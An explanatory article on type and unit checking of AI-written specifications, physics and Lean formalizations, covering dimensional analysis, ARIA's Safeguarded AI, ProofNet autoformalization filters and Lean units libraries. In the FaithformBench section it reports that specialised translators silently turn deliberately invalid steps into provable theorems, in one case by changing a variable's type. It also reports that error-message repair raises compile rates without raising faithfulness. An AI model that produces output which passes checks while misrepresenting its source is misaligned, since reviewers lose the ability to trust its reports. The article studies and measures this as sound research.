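# Type and unit checking of specifications, simulations and physics written by AI

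## What dimensions, units and types are, and where a check on them sits

A type is a label on an expression that fixes what kind of thing the expression stands for (a whole number, a piece of text, a list of dates) and therefore which operations make sense on it. Type checking automatically tests, before a program runs or a proof begins, whether every expression occurs where its type allows. Unit checking is type checking with labels that also carry physical information, so a program that adds metres to seconds fails the check before it runs. Researchers have worked on such checks since at least the 1970s, but few scientists use them. In *Incremental units-of-measure verification*, Danish, Orchard and Rice (2024) suspect that the work of adding labels to existing code puts people off.

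Type and unit checking has become more pressing because language models now write formal specifications, input files for simulations, and physics in the language of a proof assistant (software in which people write definitions and proofs and a machine checks them). A wrong unit or a misused type can make such a text describe the wrong system, even when the text looks right or the simulation runs to the end. A type or unit check takes much less work than a proof or a human review. How much it catches depends on what the type or unit labels contain and who supplied them.

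### Quantities, units and dimensions

For a checker, a quantity is a number together with its dimension or unit, such as 5.7 kilograms. A unit is an agreed amount of something, such as the kilogram, the metre or the foot. NIST's *Guide to the SI, Chapter 7*, part of the American standards institute's handbook on writing measurements, expresses a quantity A as a product, A = {A}[A], where {A} is the number and [A] is the unit. The number changes with the unit. In an example from ISO's *Quantities and units*, an international vocabulary of measurement, a mass of 5.7 kg is also a mass of 5700 g. The number without its unit, 5.7 or 5700, is a raw value. Ordinary program variables hold raw values, so the unit has to be given in a comment or the variable's name, or someone has to remember it.

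A dimension is a kind of physical quantity, such as length. Metres, inches and feet are all units of length. The ISO vocabulary has seven base dimensions (length, mass, time, electric current, temperature, amount of substance and luminous intensity), and every other dimension is a product of powers of these. For example, speed is length divided by time, and force is mass times length divided by time squared.

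### Checking an equation by its exponents

Since every dimension is a product of powers of the same seven bases, the powers alone identify it. Foster and Wolff (2023), in *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL*, define dimensions this way inside the proof assistant Isabelle: a dimension is a vector, a list of seven exponents in a fixed order. Mechanics needs only three of them. In the order length, mass, time:

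- mass is (0, 1, 0)
- speed is (1, 0, −1)
- acceleration is (1, 0, −2)
- force is (1, 1, −2)
- a pure number such as π is (0, 0, 0)

Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, dividing them subtracts one vector from the other, and squaring a quantity doubles every exponent. Two quantities can be added, subtracted, equated or compared (as in "less than") only if they have the same vector, because a sum such as ten kilograms plus ten metres has no meaning.

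*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) applies the rule to Newton's second law in a design for a compiler that tracks dimensions. The law makes force equal to mass times acceleration, so F − ma measures how far a given force departs from it. The vector of ma is (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, −2) = (1, 1, −2), which is also the vector of force, so the compiler accepts the subtraction. If someone writes velocity in place of acceleration, the vector of mv is (0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, −1) = (1, 1, −1). The exponent of time is −2 for force but −1 for mv, so the compiler rejects F − mv before the program runs.

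Every symbol in that example had a label, but real programs leave many unlabelled, and the checker then has to solve for their dimensions. Take F − mq, where q is unlabelled and has exponents x, y and z. The subtraction requires 0 + x = 1, 1 + y = 1 and 0 + z = −2, so q has the vector (1, 0, −2) and must be an acceleration. If both factors in F − pq lack labels, there are three equations for six unknowns, and many pairs of dimensions satisfy them. If q in F − mq is already labelled as a speed, the last equation becomes −1 = −2 and there is no solution. *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026), a companion paper to Haynes's, lists these same outcomes: one solution, a family of solutions, or none, which is an error. Programmers often want a family of solutions, because a function that squares its input, for example, should work on both lengths and times.

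The check is fast and always ends with an answer because the equations are linear. Danish and colleagues built their check for Fortran, a language still common in scientific computing, as an extension of a tool named CamFort. It works on units directly, with one exponent for the metre, one for the second and so on. Every sum, comparison and assignment in the program contributes an equation. The tool puts the equations into a matrix and compares its rank (the number of independent rows) with and without the columns for the known units. If the two ranks differ, the equations contradict one another and the tool reports a unit error.

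Danish and colleagues' first example is the height of a thrown object, x = ½at² + v₀t + x₀. The programmer labels three of the five variables, a, v₀ and x, and CamFort works out that t is in seconds and x₀ in metres. Danish and colleagues point out that if a checker may give a bare number whatever unit makes the equation balance, a programmer can mistakenly write ½at instead of ½at² and the checker will accept it by treating the ½ as half a second. Their tool therefore treats every number except zero as unitless inside general-purpose functions. The programmer can still attach a unit to a constant by declaring it as a named variable, for instance 2.54 with the unit "centimetres per inch".

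Agreement of exponents is a weak condition. F − 2ma and F + ma both satisfy it. Danish and colleagues note that a flipped minus sign has led to retractions from leading journals. No unit check would have found such an error. Haynes likewise relies on the physical law and numerical analysis to establish that a well-formed residual means anything. Foster and Wolff's introduction converts 30 pounds to about 9.07 kilograms, which is the figure for 20 pounds; 30 pounds are about 13.6 kilograms. Both sides are masses, so comparing dimensions would not reveal the mistake.

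### Three ways to label "speed at most 30"

Suppose an engineer or a language model writes the rule that a vehicle's speed must be at most 30 as `speed ≤ 30`. What a checker can do with this formula depends on what information is attached to each side besides its value.

If the values in the rule carry no dimension, unit or type, both sides are plain numbers. The vehicle's length or its distance from the kerb could replace its speed, and the rule would still pass. *Understanding Safety Levels in Physical Units Libraries* (2026), an article from the makers of the C++ units library mp-units, gives a similar example. A function that sets a speed limit accepts a number with no unit, so a call with 25.0 compiles whether the programmer meant kilometres per hour, metres per second or miles per hour.

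A dimension label on each side improves on this. The speed has the vector (1, 0, −1) and a length has (1, 0, 0), so a rule that compares the vehicle's length with the limit fails the check. But kilometres per hour and metres per second have the same vector. If the rule's author typed 30 and meant kilometres per hour, while the vehicle model holds its speed in metres per second, both numbers have the label "speed" and the comparison passes. Some systems avoid this by rejecting any number without a unit and converting the rest to a common unit on entry. A program that attaches the dimension directly to a raw value doesn't record which unit the value is in.

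The two readings differ by a factor of 3.6, since 30 m/s is 108 km/h and 30 km/h is about 8.3 m/s. A vehicle that reads a 30 km/h limit as 30 m/s may drive through the zone at motorway speed. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, it would hit something with about thirteen times the energy that the rule's author had allowed. The opposite mistake would hold a vehicle to 8.3 m/s where it could have gone at 30 m/s, which is inconvenient but probably safer.

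When the two sides are labelled "metres per second" and "kilometres per hour", a machine can detect the mismatch. Designers differ on what should happen next. mp-units converts automatically. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) makes even adding metres to feet an error until the programmer writes an explicit conversion. The stricter design has an advantage for specifications that a machine writes and a person reviews, because every conversion appears in the text.

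In Allen's system, conversion factors come from declarations such as "a yard is 3 feet" and "a foot is 0.3048 metres". If someone adds a mistyped "a yard is 0.9 metres", the declarations contradict one another, because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144. Allen gives an exact test for such contradictions, with a machine-checked proof that it finds them all. The test only compares declarations with one another, so it misses a wrong factor that contradicts no other declaration. For some programs, such as one that converts a length from metres to feet and back, Allen can show that the wrong factor doesn't affect the result.

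The best-known unit failure, the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, shows why the distinction between dimension and unit matters. Ground software reported the impulse of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds, but the interface required newton-seconds. Impulse is force multiplied by time, so its dimension vector is (1, 1, −1) in either unit, and a check on dimensions alone would have accepted the data. According to the mp-units article, unit safety would have turned the $327 million loss into a compile-time error. This is true only if the unit travels with the number from one program to the other. If the first program writes raw values to a file and the second labels them "newton-seconds" when it reads them, the spacecraft is still lost even though each program is consistent by itself.

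Smaller errors of the same kind are common. Allen cites a survey in which a lightweight detector found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. Allen also cites a weather model with an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

Unit labels also miss some errors, because different quantities can share a unit. ISO notes that torque and energy have the same dimension but by convention are not the same kind of quantity. The hertz, for frequency, and the becquerel, for radioactive decays, are both "one per second", and many units libraries will add one to the other without raising an error. The mp-units library has a further layer of labels for such cases. In the speed example, the corresponding mistake would be to compare the limit with the speed of the wrong vehicle, or with speed through the air when the rule applies to speed over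 the ground, since all of these are in metres per second.

### Valid proofs about the wrong model

One design for AI safety shows why a mislabelled 30 matters so much, because it relies on formal texts throughout. In 2024 a group of researchers introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee of safety. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification states, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI system or whatever produced the proof, since the verifier can be a small program that experts have examined closely.

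Such models exist for modest systems. *Hybrid Systems Verification with Isabelle/HOL* (2021) models an autonomous boat, with a variable s for its speed, a constant S for its maximum speed, differential equations for its motion, and separate variables for the speed and heading that the controller requests. The proofs show that certain statements that are true at the start remain true as the boat moves and the controller acts.

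But the verifier guarantees only that the specification holds if the world behaves like the model. It does not check whether the world does behave that way, or whether the specification states what people wanted. Suppose that a controller never lets a vehicle's speed exceed 25, that the model's equations of motion are in metres per second, and that the specification is speed ≤ 30, copied from a traffic rule in kilometres per hour. The proof takes one line, since 25 is less than 30, but the vehicle may drive at 90 km/h where the rule allows 30. A stronger verifier would not help, because every step of the proof is valid.

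A unit check on the specification would have stopped this error if both numbers had carried their units. In Foster and Wolff's system, the type of a quantity includes its dimension and its system of units, so "20 metres = 30 pounds" is a type error. Isabelle rejects it before any proof attempt can begin, rather than accepting it as a false statement to be refuted.

### What ARIA expects AI agents to write

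The largest test of such ideas under way in Britain is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. David Dalrymple, who helped develop the guaranteed-safe design, launched the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. It has run since mid-2024, and its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from fine-tuning specialised AI models to tools that general-purpose models can use. Ammann's reason is that AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and the ability to verify it has fallen behind.

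Agents are to write program code, chip designs, cryptographic components, scientific models, decision-support tools and control systems for physical equipment. They are also to help write the world models, specifications and proofs that go with these. This differs considerably from having human experts write the model and an AI system only satisfy it. If one agent drafts the vehicle's equations and another drafts "speed at most 30", it is possible that nobody chose the unit of the 30.

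The planned tooling involves four lines of work. The first is theoretical and aims to develop a common mathematical language in which people can express and combine many existing kinds of model, from differential equations to circuits, along with specifications such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. The second is infrastructure for storing formal texts as structured objects that many agents can edit in parallel. Its most relevant feature is "proof-aware writes", which let the database reject a change that comes without a proof, so that any stored theorem is true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. The third is interfaces through which people can write, question and audit specifications. The fourth is institutions that decide what the specifications should require and who may rely on the results.

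Ammann argues that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so humans have to examine these. Ammann therefore calls for tools that expose hidden assumptions and edge cases. A missing unit is a clear example of a hidden assumption, and a machine can find it without understanding the system. Ammann's requirements for the infrastructure do not include a unit check, but one would fit naturally in a database that already tests each change before storing it.

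The programme's first applications may not show the need for unit checking. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, and verified cybersecurity software deals mostly with bytes, addresses and permissions, for which ordinary types are enough. Physical units become important in the systems that the thesis places later, such as energy grids, transport and medical devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so others may have to do much of that work.

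### Where the check runs

In a chain of this kind, the type and unit check comes after an agent has written the world model and the specification and before the verifier checks a proof. It has to cover both texts together. In speed ≤ 30, for example, the speed comes from the model and the 30 from the specification, so a tool that examined each file separately would find no fault in either. A rejection at this point shows the agent where two labels conflict before anyone spends hours of computing on a proof about a meaningless statement. The same check can run again whenever an agent edits the model, which is when new mismatches are likely to appear.

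The check passes if the labels in a text agree with one another. It cannot test them against the vehicle, the road sign or the thruster. When a person reads "30 km/h" off the sign and types in the unit, the label is evidence independent of the formula, so a clash between the two shows that at least one is wrong. An agent that writes the formula and the labels together may carry a single misunderstanding into both. If it took the sign to mean metres per second, it will write 30 m/s in the specification, the model will match, and the check will pass.

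## ProofNet: type checking as a filter on machine-translated mathematics

Mathematics exercises are convenient for measuring how useful type checking is, because they have types but no units, and a person who knows the subject can judge whether a translation keeps the original meaning. ProofNet, a benchmark from 2023, contains 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, each written in English and in the language of the proof assistant Lean. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) used ProofNet to test a simple method, which is to ask a language model for many translations of the same exercise and discard those that Lean rejects. Autoformalization is automatic translation into a formal language, and here it covers only the statement of an exercise, without the proof.

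The models of 2024 were poor at translating mathematics into Lean. GPT-4o, the best that Poiroux and colleagues tested, translated 34.9% of the test exercises faithfully, meaning that the Lean statement had the same meaning as the English. Only 43.6% of its translations passed Lean's type check. A type-check filter would therefore have removed 87% of its unfaithful translations (56.4 of 65.1 percentage points).

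### What Lean checks in a statement

One ProofNet exercise asks for a proof that if a is rational and not zero, and x is irrational, then a + x is irrational. A faithful Lean version is:

`theorem t (a : ℚ) (x : ℝ) (ha : a ≠ 0) (hx : Irrational x) : Irrational (a + x)`

The brackets declare two variables with their types (a is rational, x is real) and two hypotheses about them. The conclusion follows the last colon.

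Lean first looks up every name. `Irrational` exists in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but a model that invents a type named `IrratNum` gets an error. Lean then checks that each argument has the right type. `Irrational` takes a real number, so applying it to a matrix fails. The sum `a + x` passes because Mathlib has a standard conversion from rational to real numbers. Finally, the whole statement must be a proposition, something that could have a proof. Lean would reject `a + x` alone as the conclusion because it is a number. These checks don't require a proof. The writer puts the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go, and Lean accepts the statement with a warning.

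Now suppose the translator forgets that a is rational:

`theorem t (a x : ℝ) (ha : a ≠ 0) (hx : Irrational x) : Irrational (a + x)`

This also passes but is false. If x is √2 and a is −√2, their sum is 0, which is rational. Poiroux and colleagues found this omission in a translation that had passed the check. Another translation had two faults. The exercise concerned a Hausdorff space that is locally compact at one point. The translation replaced "Hausdorff" with a weaker condition, which made the theorem stronger than the one in the book, and it assumed local compactness everywhere, which made the theorem weaker.

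The labels in such a statement come from both Mathlib's human authors, who defined `Irrational` for real numbers, and the model, which assigned a type to `a`. Lean can detect a clash between the two. There is none here, because `a` is a real number, as `Irrational` requires.

### Fifty translations per exercise

The prompt contains twelve worked examples, and the model writes 50 translations of an exercise at temperature 0.7, which adds enough randomness for them to differ. A script removes any proofs, adds `sorry`, and gives every theorem a dummy name, since a name that Mathlib already uses would cause an irrelevant error. Lean then checks all 50 translations, and the script discards the ones that fail.

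Poiroux and colleagues tried two methods for choosing among the remaining candidates. Majority vote takes the most frequent text, while the Self-BLEU similarity score takes the candidate whose wording overlaps most with the others. They used a random pick as a baseline. People then compared each chosen statement with the English and counted any deviation in meaning as an error.

ProofNet has 185 exercises for validation and 186 for the final test. The comparison with and without the filter used the validation set. All figures in the table are percentages of these exercises. "No filter" means one random sample per exercise. With the filter, an exercise counts towards the compile rate if at least one of its 50 samples passed.

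| Model | Compile rate, no filter | Faithful, no filter | Compile rate, filter | Faithful, filter and random pick | Faithful, filter and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 10.8 | 4.9 | 42.7 | 13.5 | 17.3 |
| Llemma-7B | 26.5 | 6.5 | 84.9 | 18.9 | 27.6 |
| Llemma-34B | 25.4 | 9.2 | 89.7 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 25.9 | 65.9 | 45.4 | 49.2 |

The filter alone nearly tripled the share of faithful translations for the three smaller models and raised GPT-4o's by three quarters. Voting or similarity without the filter did little, raising GPT-4o from 29.2%, the share for its single most likely translation, to about 31%. On the test set, the filter and similarity score together raised GPT-4o from 34.9% to 53.2% and Llemma-7B from 12.4% to 36.6%. The best earlier result on ProofNet, with an older version of Lean, was 16.1%.

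However, the statements that passed were somewhat less reliable. When GPT-4o's most likely translation passed Lean, it was faithful in 86% of cases (29.2 out of 34.0). With fifty attempts and the filter, 75% were faithful (49.2 out of 65.9). The extra exercises were probably the harder ones, where the model needed many attempts to produce anything Lean would accept.

### The arithmetic of the filter

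Suppose that a share p of the samples is faithful, that faithful samples pass the type check at rate r, and that unfaithful ones pass at rate q. Of all samples, a share pr is then faithful and passes, and a share (1 − p)q is unfaithful and passes. The faithful share of the survivors is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

The same result is easier to read as odds. The odds that a sample is faithful are p to 1 − p before the filter, and the filter multiplies them by r/q. The improvement therefore depends only on how many times more often faithful samples pass than unfaithful ones.

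If 20 of 100 samples are faithful (p = 0.2), and type checking passes 90% of the faithful samples (r = 0.9) and 20% of the unfaithful ones (q = 0.2), then 18 faithful and 16 unfaithful samples pass. The faithful share rises from 20% to 18/34, or 53%.

If q is 0.8 instead, 64 unfaithful samples pass and the share is 18/82, or 22%, so the filter has barely raised it. If q equals r, the share stays at p. In either case, drawing more samples doesn't change the share.

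A low r is worse. Suppose an exercise uses a concept that Mathlib doesn't define. Lean rejects a translation that refers to the missing concept by name, but accepts one that substitutes a similar concept from the library. If r falls to 0.1 while q stays at 0.2, 2 faithful and 16 unfaithful samples pass, and the faithful share drops from 20% to 11%. The filter now favors unfaithful translations, and the remedy is to write the missing definition.

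Poiroux and colleagues count any translation that Lean rejects as wrong, so r is 1 and a missing definition lowers p. For GPT-4o, p was 25.9% and 34.0% of random samples passed, so q was about 11%. The formula gives a faithful share of 76%, but the measured share, among exercises with at least one passing translation, was 69%. The formula overestimates because it pools all the samples, whereas the filter works on one exercise at a time and p varies between exercises. If p is zero for an exercise, the filter can only return a wrong statement or nothing.

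A later paper by the same authors reports a case where q is close to r. It used 50 problems from another benchmark, each of which requires the translator to work out the answer before stating the result. With the filter, Llemma-7B produced a translation that Lean accepted for all 50, but only 8% of these translations were faithful.

Since then, developers have deliberately raised q, though they don't describe it that way. When a translation fails, they return Lean's error message to the model and ask for a repair instead of discarding the translation. In *MechGeo* (2026), a system for Euclidean geometry, two rounds of repair raised the share of statements accepted from 83.1% to 96.9%. Repairs remove the errors that a type check can detect, so passing the check afterwards is weaker evidence about a statement's meaning. For MechGeo, three experts judged the meaning of 200 statements separately.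 Some translations of physics also compile but drift from their source.

### Corrected answers and a test of equivalence

The paper appeared at a conference in November 2025 with a new title, *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, and a different emphasis. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025) focus mostly on how to measure faithfulness, and the type-check filter is one of the methods they measure. Human grading had limited how many experiments they could run, so they wanted an automatic substitute.

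Their substitute, BEq+, compares a translation with a reference answer. It tries to prove each from the other, using a fixed set of Lean's automatic proof methods, and counts them as equivalent if both attempts succeed. It builds on a test named BEq, which *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried on 200 pairs of statements labelled by experts. BEq's results matched the experts' labels on 90.5% of the pairs, and it never counted two statements as equivalent when the experts had judged that they weren't.

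On 3,752 annotated translations, BEq+ was right 98.0% of the time when it accepted one, but it accepted only 48.3% of the faithful ones, and only 29.6% for the longest statements. A stronger prover would not simply fix this, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. Each can be proved from the other by ignoring it and proving the goal directly, so the test is informative only if the prover is too weak to do that. BEq+ is sometimes strong enough. In one case the reference theorem was that if a divides b among the Gaussian integers (complex numbers with whole-number parts), then a divides b among the ordinary integers. BEq+ accepted the translation "if a divides b, then a divides b". BEq+ also gives no partial credit. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises all proof-based tests for this and instead grades how similar two statements are.

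The revision also corrected the benchmark. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean entries, some by letting a prover look for suspiciously easy proofs. On the corrected version, ProofNet#, the filter and similarity score raised GPT-4o's result on the test set from 31.0% to 45.1%, a large gain, though smaller than the first version's 18 points. A second new benchmark, RLM25, has 619 statements from six research-level projects. These statements often rely on definitions in the project's own files, so models run into the missing-definition problem and struggle unless they see those files.

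*Ground False*, a later audit, found more errors in the original ProofNet. It examined 367 formalizations, all of them official reference answers, and judged 28% false and another 27% unfaithful, though true or at least not false. Presumably nearly all of the 367 passed Lean's type check. These errors affect Poiroux's 2024 results fairly little, because people graded the translations against the English. They are a bigger problem for any score that counts agreement with the reference answers, since a faithful translation can lose credit for disagreeing with a wrong answer.

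### Judges and contradiction tests

An equivalence test needs a reference translation, and someone translating a new text doesn't have one. The usual replacement is a second language model that checks whether the original and the translation match. *ProofBridge* (2025) builds this check into the translation loop. Lean checks the types, another test compares the meanings, and the model gets up to five attempts to pass both.

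*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to measure how far compile rates overstate faithfulness. A translation counted as faithful if Lean accepted it and two models from different companies both approved it. This criterion agreed with the majority of human graders on 91.5% of a random sample, and most of its mistakes were rejections of good translations. Across eight systems and 227 university-level statements, the share of translations that compiled exceeded the share that counted as faithful by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

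The gap was largest for an agent that could use Lean and other tools. Lean accepted 87.2% of its statements, while the judges approved 57.7%. Human reviewers checked all the rejected statements and confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates. Most of the agent's gain in compile rate came from Lean's error messages, and nearly half of that gain came from statements the judges rejected. In the formula, Lean's feedback was raising q.

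GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, approved 83% of the translations by each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to the translators and nearly all the others to the judge. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own translations, although Zhang and colleagues had validated the procedure on human labels. If the result holds, the strongest models now translate a single undergraduate statement correctly nearly every time, leaving few errors for a type-check filter to catch in such material.

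For weaker translators or harder texts, it matters how much a second test adds to the first. The formula applies again to the survivors, with new values of r and q. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) states that a second check helps only if it catches a good part of the errors that the first one missed. On a ProofNet sample, one of that paper's checks caught 54% of the meaning errors and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound outputs. At those rates, it would reduce the 18 faithful and 16 unfaithful survivors in the example above to about 15 faithful and 7 unfaithful, raising the faithful share from 53% to 67%.

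Some tests need neither a reference nor a judge's opinion. One looks for contradictory hypotheses, which make a theorem true for an empty reason because anything follows from a contradiction. A prover tries to derive a falsehood from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the statement is probably a bad translation, although a faithful version of "show that no rational number has the square 12" may assume that there is one and conclude with a contradiction. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) combines a search for counterexamples with an alignment score and checks on which axioms and proof methods a proof uses. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) goes further and compares the formal statement's consequences, and the statements that imply it, with those the English text leads one to expect.

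### Translators that repair faulty reasoning

All these experiments start from correct mathematics written in English. A verifier is most useful when the mathematics is wrong, for example when someone formalizes a model's chain of reasoning to find the bad step, and the translator then has to preserve the error so that the verifier can catch it.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They collected 12,784 steps from mathematical arguments that human experts had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 make a small change to each step to make it invalid. Model judges rated 97.8% of the changes effective, and human spot checks broadly agreed. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute every translation. If a false step became a provable theorem, the translator had silently corrected it. Cases where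 the prover could do neither were not counted as evidence, so the measured rates are, if anything, too low.

All four specialised translators (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) made such corrections at high rates. Goedel was the best at translating valid steps, but on the three harder datasets of the four it was also the most likely to turn invalid steps into theorems. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made these corrections considerably less often. Cornish and colleagues think the corrections are probably a side effect of training specialised translators to produce correct Lean.

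In one case, the repair changed a type. The step concerned a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration had replaced the correct value, 45, with 51. Kimina declared x to be a real number when given the correct version, but a natural number when given the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis was impossible and the false conclusion followed from it. Lean's type checker accepted the translation because 3ˣ is also defined when x is a natural number. A test for contradictory hypotheses would probably have caught the error.

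The result is a reason not to use provability as a filter in the way type checking is used. If the source is false, its faithful translations are also false, and a sound prover will never prove them. The formula's r is then zero, and every translation that passes the filter is unfaithful. This would matter for safety specifications, because authors need to know when their requirements contradict themselves. Cornish and colleagues suggest running the same kind of test on translators of specifications.

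### From single statements to whole theories

Textbook statements depend on definitions and conventions from earlier pages. One ProofNet exercise comes from a linear algebra book where F stands for either the real or the complex numbers, a convention introduced early in the book. ProofNet's reference answer covers only the complex case. The answer type-checks, and a reader who sees only the exercise cannot notice the omission. Later theorems that rely on this answer will also lack the real case.

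*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes how such faults spread when agents formalize an entire textbook. One agent left out a condition on variables that appeared at the very end of a long definition. Lean accepted the definition, and the other early checks missed the omission. A later agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the definition, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Statements that are too loose are harder to notice, because the lemmas that build on them become trivially easy to prove. In some cases later agents worked around a false statement, and the whole chain that depended on it had to be discarded.

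*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether models can find these faults. Eight models received 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, with the relevant definitions and conventions. They had to match each phrase with its Lean counterpart and mark the match as faithful or not. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 47.8% on a measure that combines the share of real defects it located with the share of its reported defects that were real.

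Astra separated faithful from unfaithful statements with 93.1% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A judge of this quality can filter out bad translations. It is less suitable for guiding repairs, since an agent that fixes only the reported defects will usually leave others in place.

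Feng and colleagues also withheld the context from 146 pairs, which made 85 of them impossible to judge. Astra recognised this in only 28.2% of those 85. In the rest, it usually made its own assumption and gave a definite verdict, much as an engineer might read a bare "30" as metres per second without noticing the choice. The mathematics was not the difficulty, since Astra judged both the faithful and the unfaithful version correctly in 96.9% of cases when Feng and colleagues stated which reading applied.

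## Units in proof assistants: why a false E = mc can still compile

Mathlib has types for rational numbers and topological spaces but none for masses or speeds. Someone who formalizes physics with Mathlib alone has to declare every quantity as a real number, and Lean then accepts this version of Einstein's equation with the square missing:

`example (E m c : ℝ) : E = m * c := sorry`

Walck (2025) asked in May, in the Lean community chat thread *physical units*, whether anyone was working on dimensions and units. Several people were or soon would be, and the thread grew into a comparison of competing designs. Most of the designs reject E = mc if E, m and c are quantities. But they also let the user extract the number from a quantity, and the false equation compiles when it is written with those numbers. In September 2025, developers of two of the libraries argued about whether this matters.

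### Tao's types and equality by computation

In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao posted a units library he had written as an exercise. Its main type is `Scalar d`, a real number tagged with a dimension d. `Mass`, `Speed` and `Momentum` are names for `Scalar` with particular exponents filled in. A `Scalar` has a single field, `val`, which according to the library's documentation, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, holds the quantity's numerical value in some standard set of units, such as SI.

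The types of the operations contain the rules of dimensional arithmetic. Addition takes two quantities of type `Scalar d` and returns a third. Multiplication takes a `Scalar d₁` and a `Scalar d₂` and returns a `Scalar (d₁ + d₂)`, since multiplying quantities adds their exponents. A theorem in this style reads:

```
example (F : Force) (m : Mass) (a : Acceleration) (h : F = m * a)
    (h₁ : m = 5 • kilogram) (h₂ : a = 2 • meter / second**2) :
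    F = 10 • newton
```

Lean accepts `F = m * a` only if both sides have the same type. The type on the left contains the exponents of force, and the type on the right contains a sum, the exponents of mass plus those of acceleration. Because these expressions differ, Lean unfolds the definitions and does the arithmetic. If both types reduce to the same expression, they are definitionally equal, and Lean treats them as the same type. Here the integer sums match the exponents of force, so no proof is needed. Momentum and mass times speed have the same type for the same reason.

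Lean cannot complete the evaluation when the exponents are unknown. In a general lemma about quantities x and y with arbitrary dimensions d₁ and d₂, it has no integers to add, so it treats `Scalar (d₁ + d₂)` and `Scalar (d₂ + d₁)` as different types, and even "xy = yx" fails the type check. The two sums are equal, but Lean needs a proof of this. Tao therefore added a cast, which changes a quantity's type from `Scalar d` to `Scalar d'` without changing its number, and requires a proof that d = d'. By default, Lean searches for this proof with `module`, an automatic method for linear equations. If it finds none, the cast is an error. A cast from mass times speed to energy always fails because the dimensions differ, so no proof exists.

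Integer exponents can't express volts per square root of a hertz, the unit engineers use to measure electrical noise. Tao expected rational exponents to stop Lean from automatically recognizing that types agree, because Lean normally doesn't unfold rational arithmetic during a type check. Eric Wieser, another participant, pointed out a command that permits the unfolding, and Tao switched to rationals.

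Tao's library also has a larger type, `Formal`, which contains quantities of all dimensions and their sums, so that Mathlib's usual algebra methods work on them. Lean's type checker accepts E = mc as a statement about elements of `Formal`, but the statement cannot be proved for a non-zero mass. `Formal` stores each dimension in a separate slot, and mc has the dimension of momentum, so the two sides can be equal only if both are zero. LeanPhysBench, a benchmark of physics problems for language models, later built on Tao's types.

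### Dimensions that users can add

*lean-units*, by the engineer Alfredo Moreira-Rosa, adapts Tao's lemmas with permission and removes the fixed list of base dimensions. A dimension is a table of names and rational exponents. Force, for example, is M ↦ 1, L ↦ 1, T ↦ −2. A user can add a new base dimension in one line, which Moreira-Rosa wanted for financial software:

```
def_base_dimension Currency := "C"
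def_derived_dimension Price := Currency / Mass
```

Medicine has a similar need. In Walck's thread, Dominic Steinitz described a Haskell library whose fixed set of dimensions had none for erythropoietin, a hormone that doctors measure in International Units. He had to label these units as moles, although they don't convert to moles. A checker will then allow a hormone dose to be added to an ordinary amount of substance.

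In lean-units, a quantity's type can include either a dimension or a specific unit. The `↑` operator casts between units with the same dimension and conversion factor, while `into` converts between any units with the same dimension. Hertz and becquerel are different units, so nobody can add them by accident, but an explicit `↑` can still cast one to the other because their dimensions and conversion factors match.

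### The dimension as data

Bobbin, Jones and colleagues started from a different design in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2025). They had tried putting the dimension in the type but found it unusable, because Lean didn't recognise the two sides of v = x/t as having the same type. In the draft Bobbin posted in August 2025, all physical variables had the same type, and each was a pair of a value and a dimension.

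Addition then has to return something even for a velocity plus a time. The draft used Hilbert's epsilon operator, which picks an object with a stated property without specifying which one. The property here was that a dimension added to itself gives itself. That property doesn't cover the sum of two different dimensions, so the result is some dimension that nobody can identify. Bobbin explained that a user could write velocity + time = force but could not prove it homogeneous (the same dimension on both sides). Wieser noted that the sums could no longer be evaluated and that addition was no longer commutative.

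Under this design, E = mc compiles. It equates two pairs whose second components differ, so it is false, but a type-check filter would accept it.

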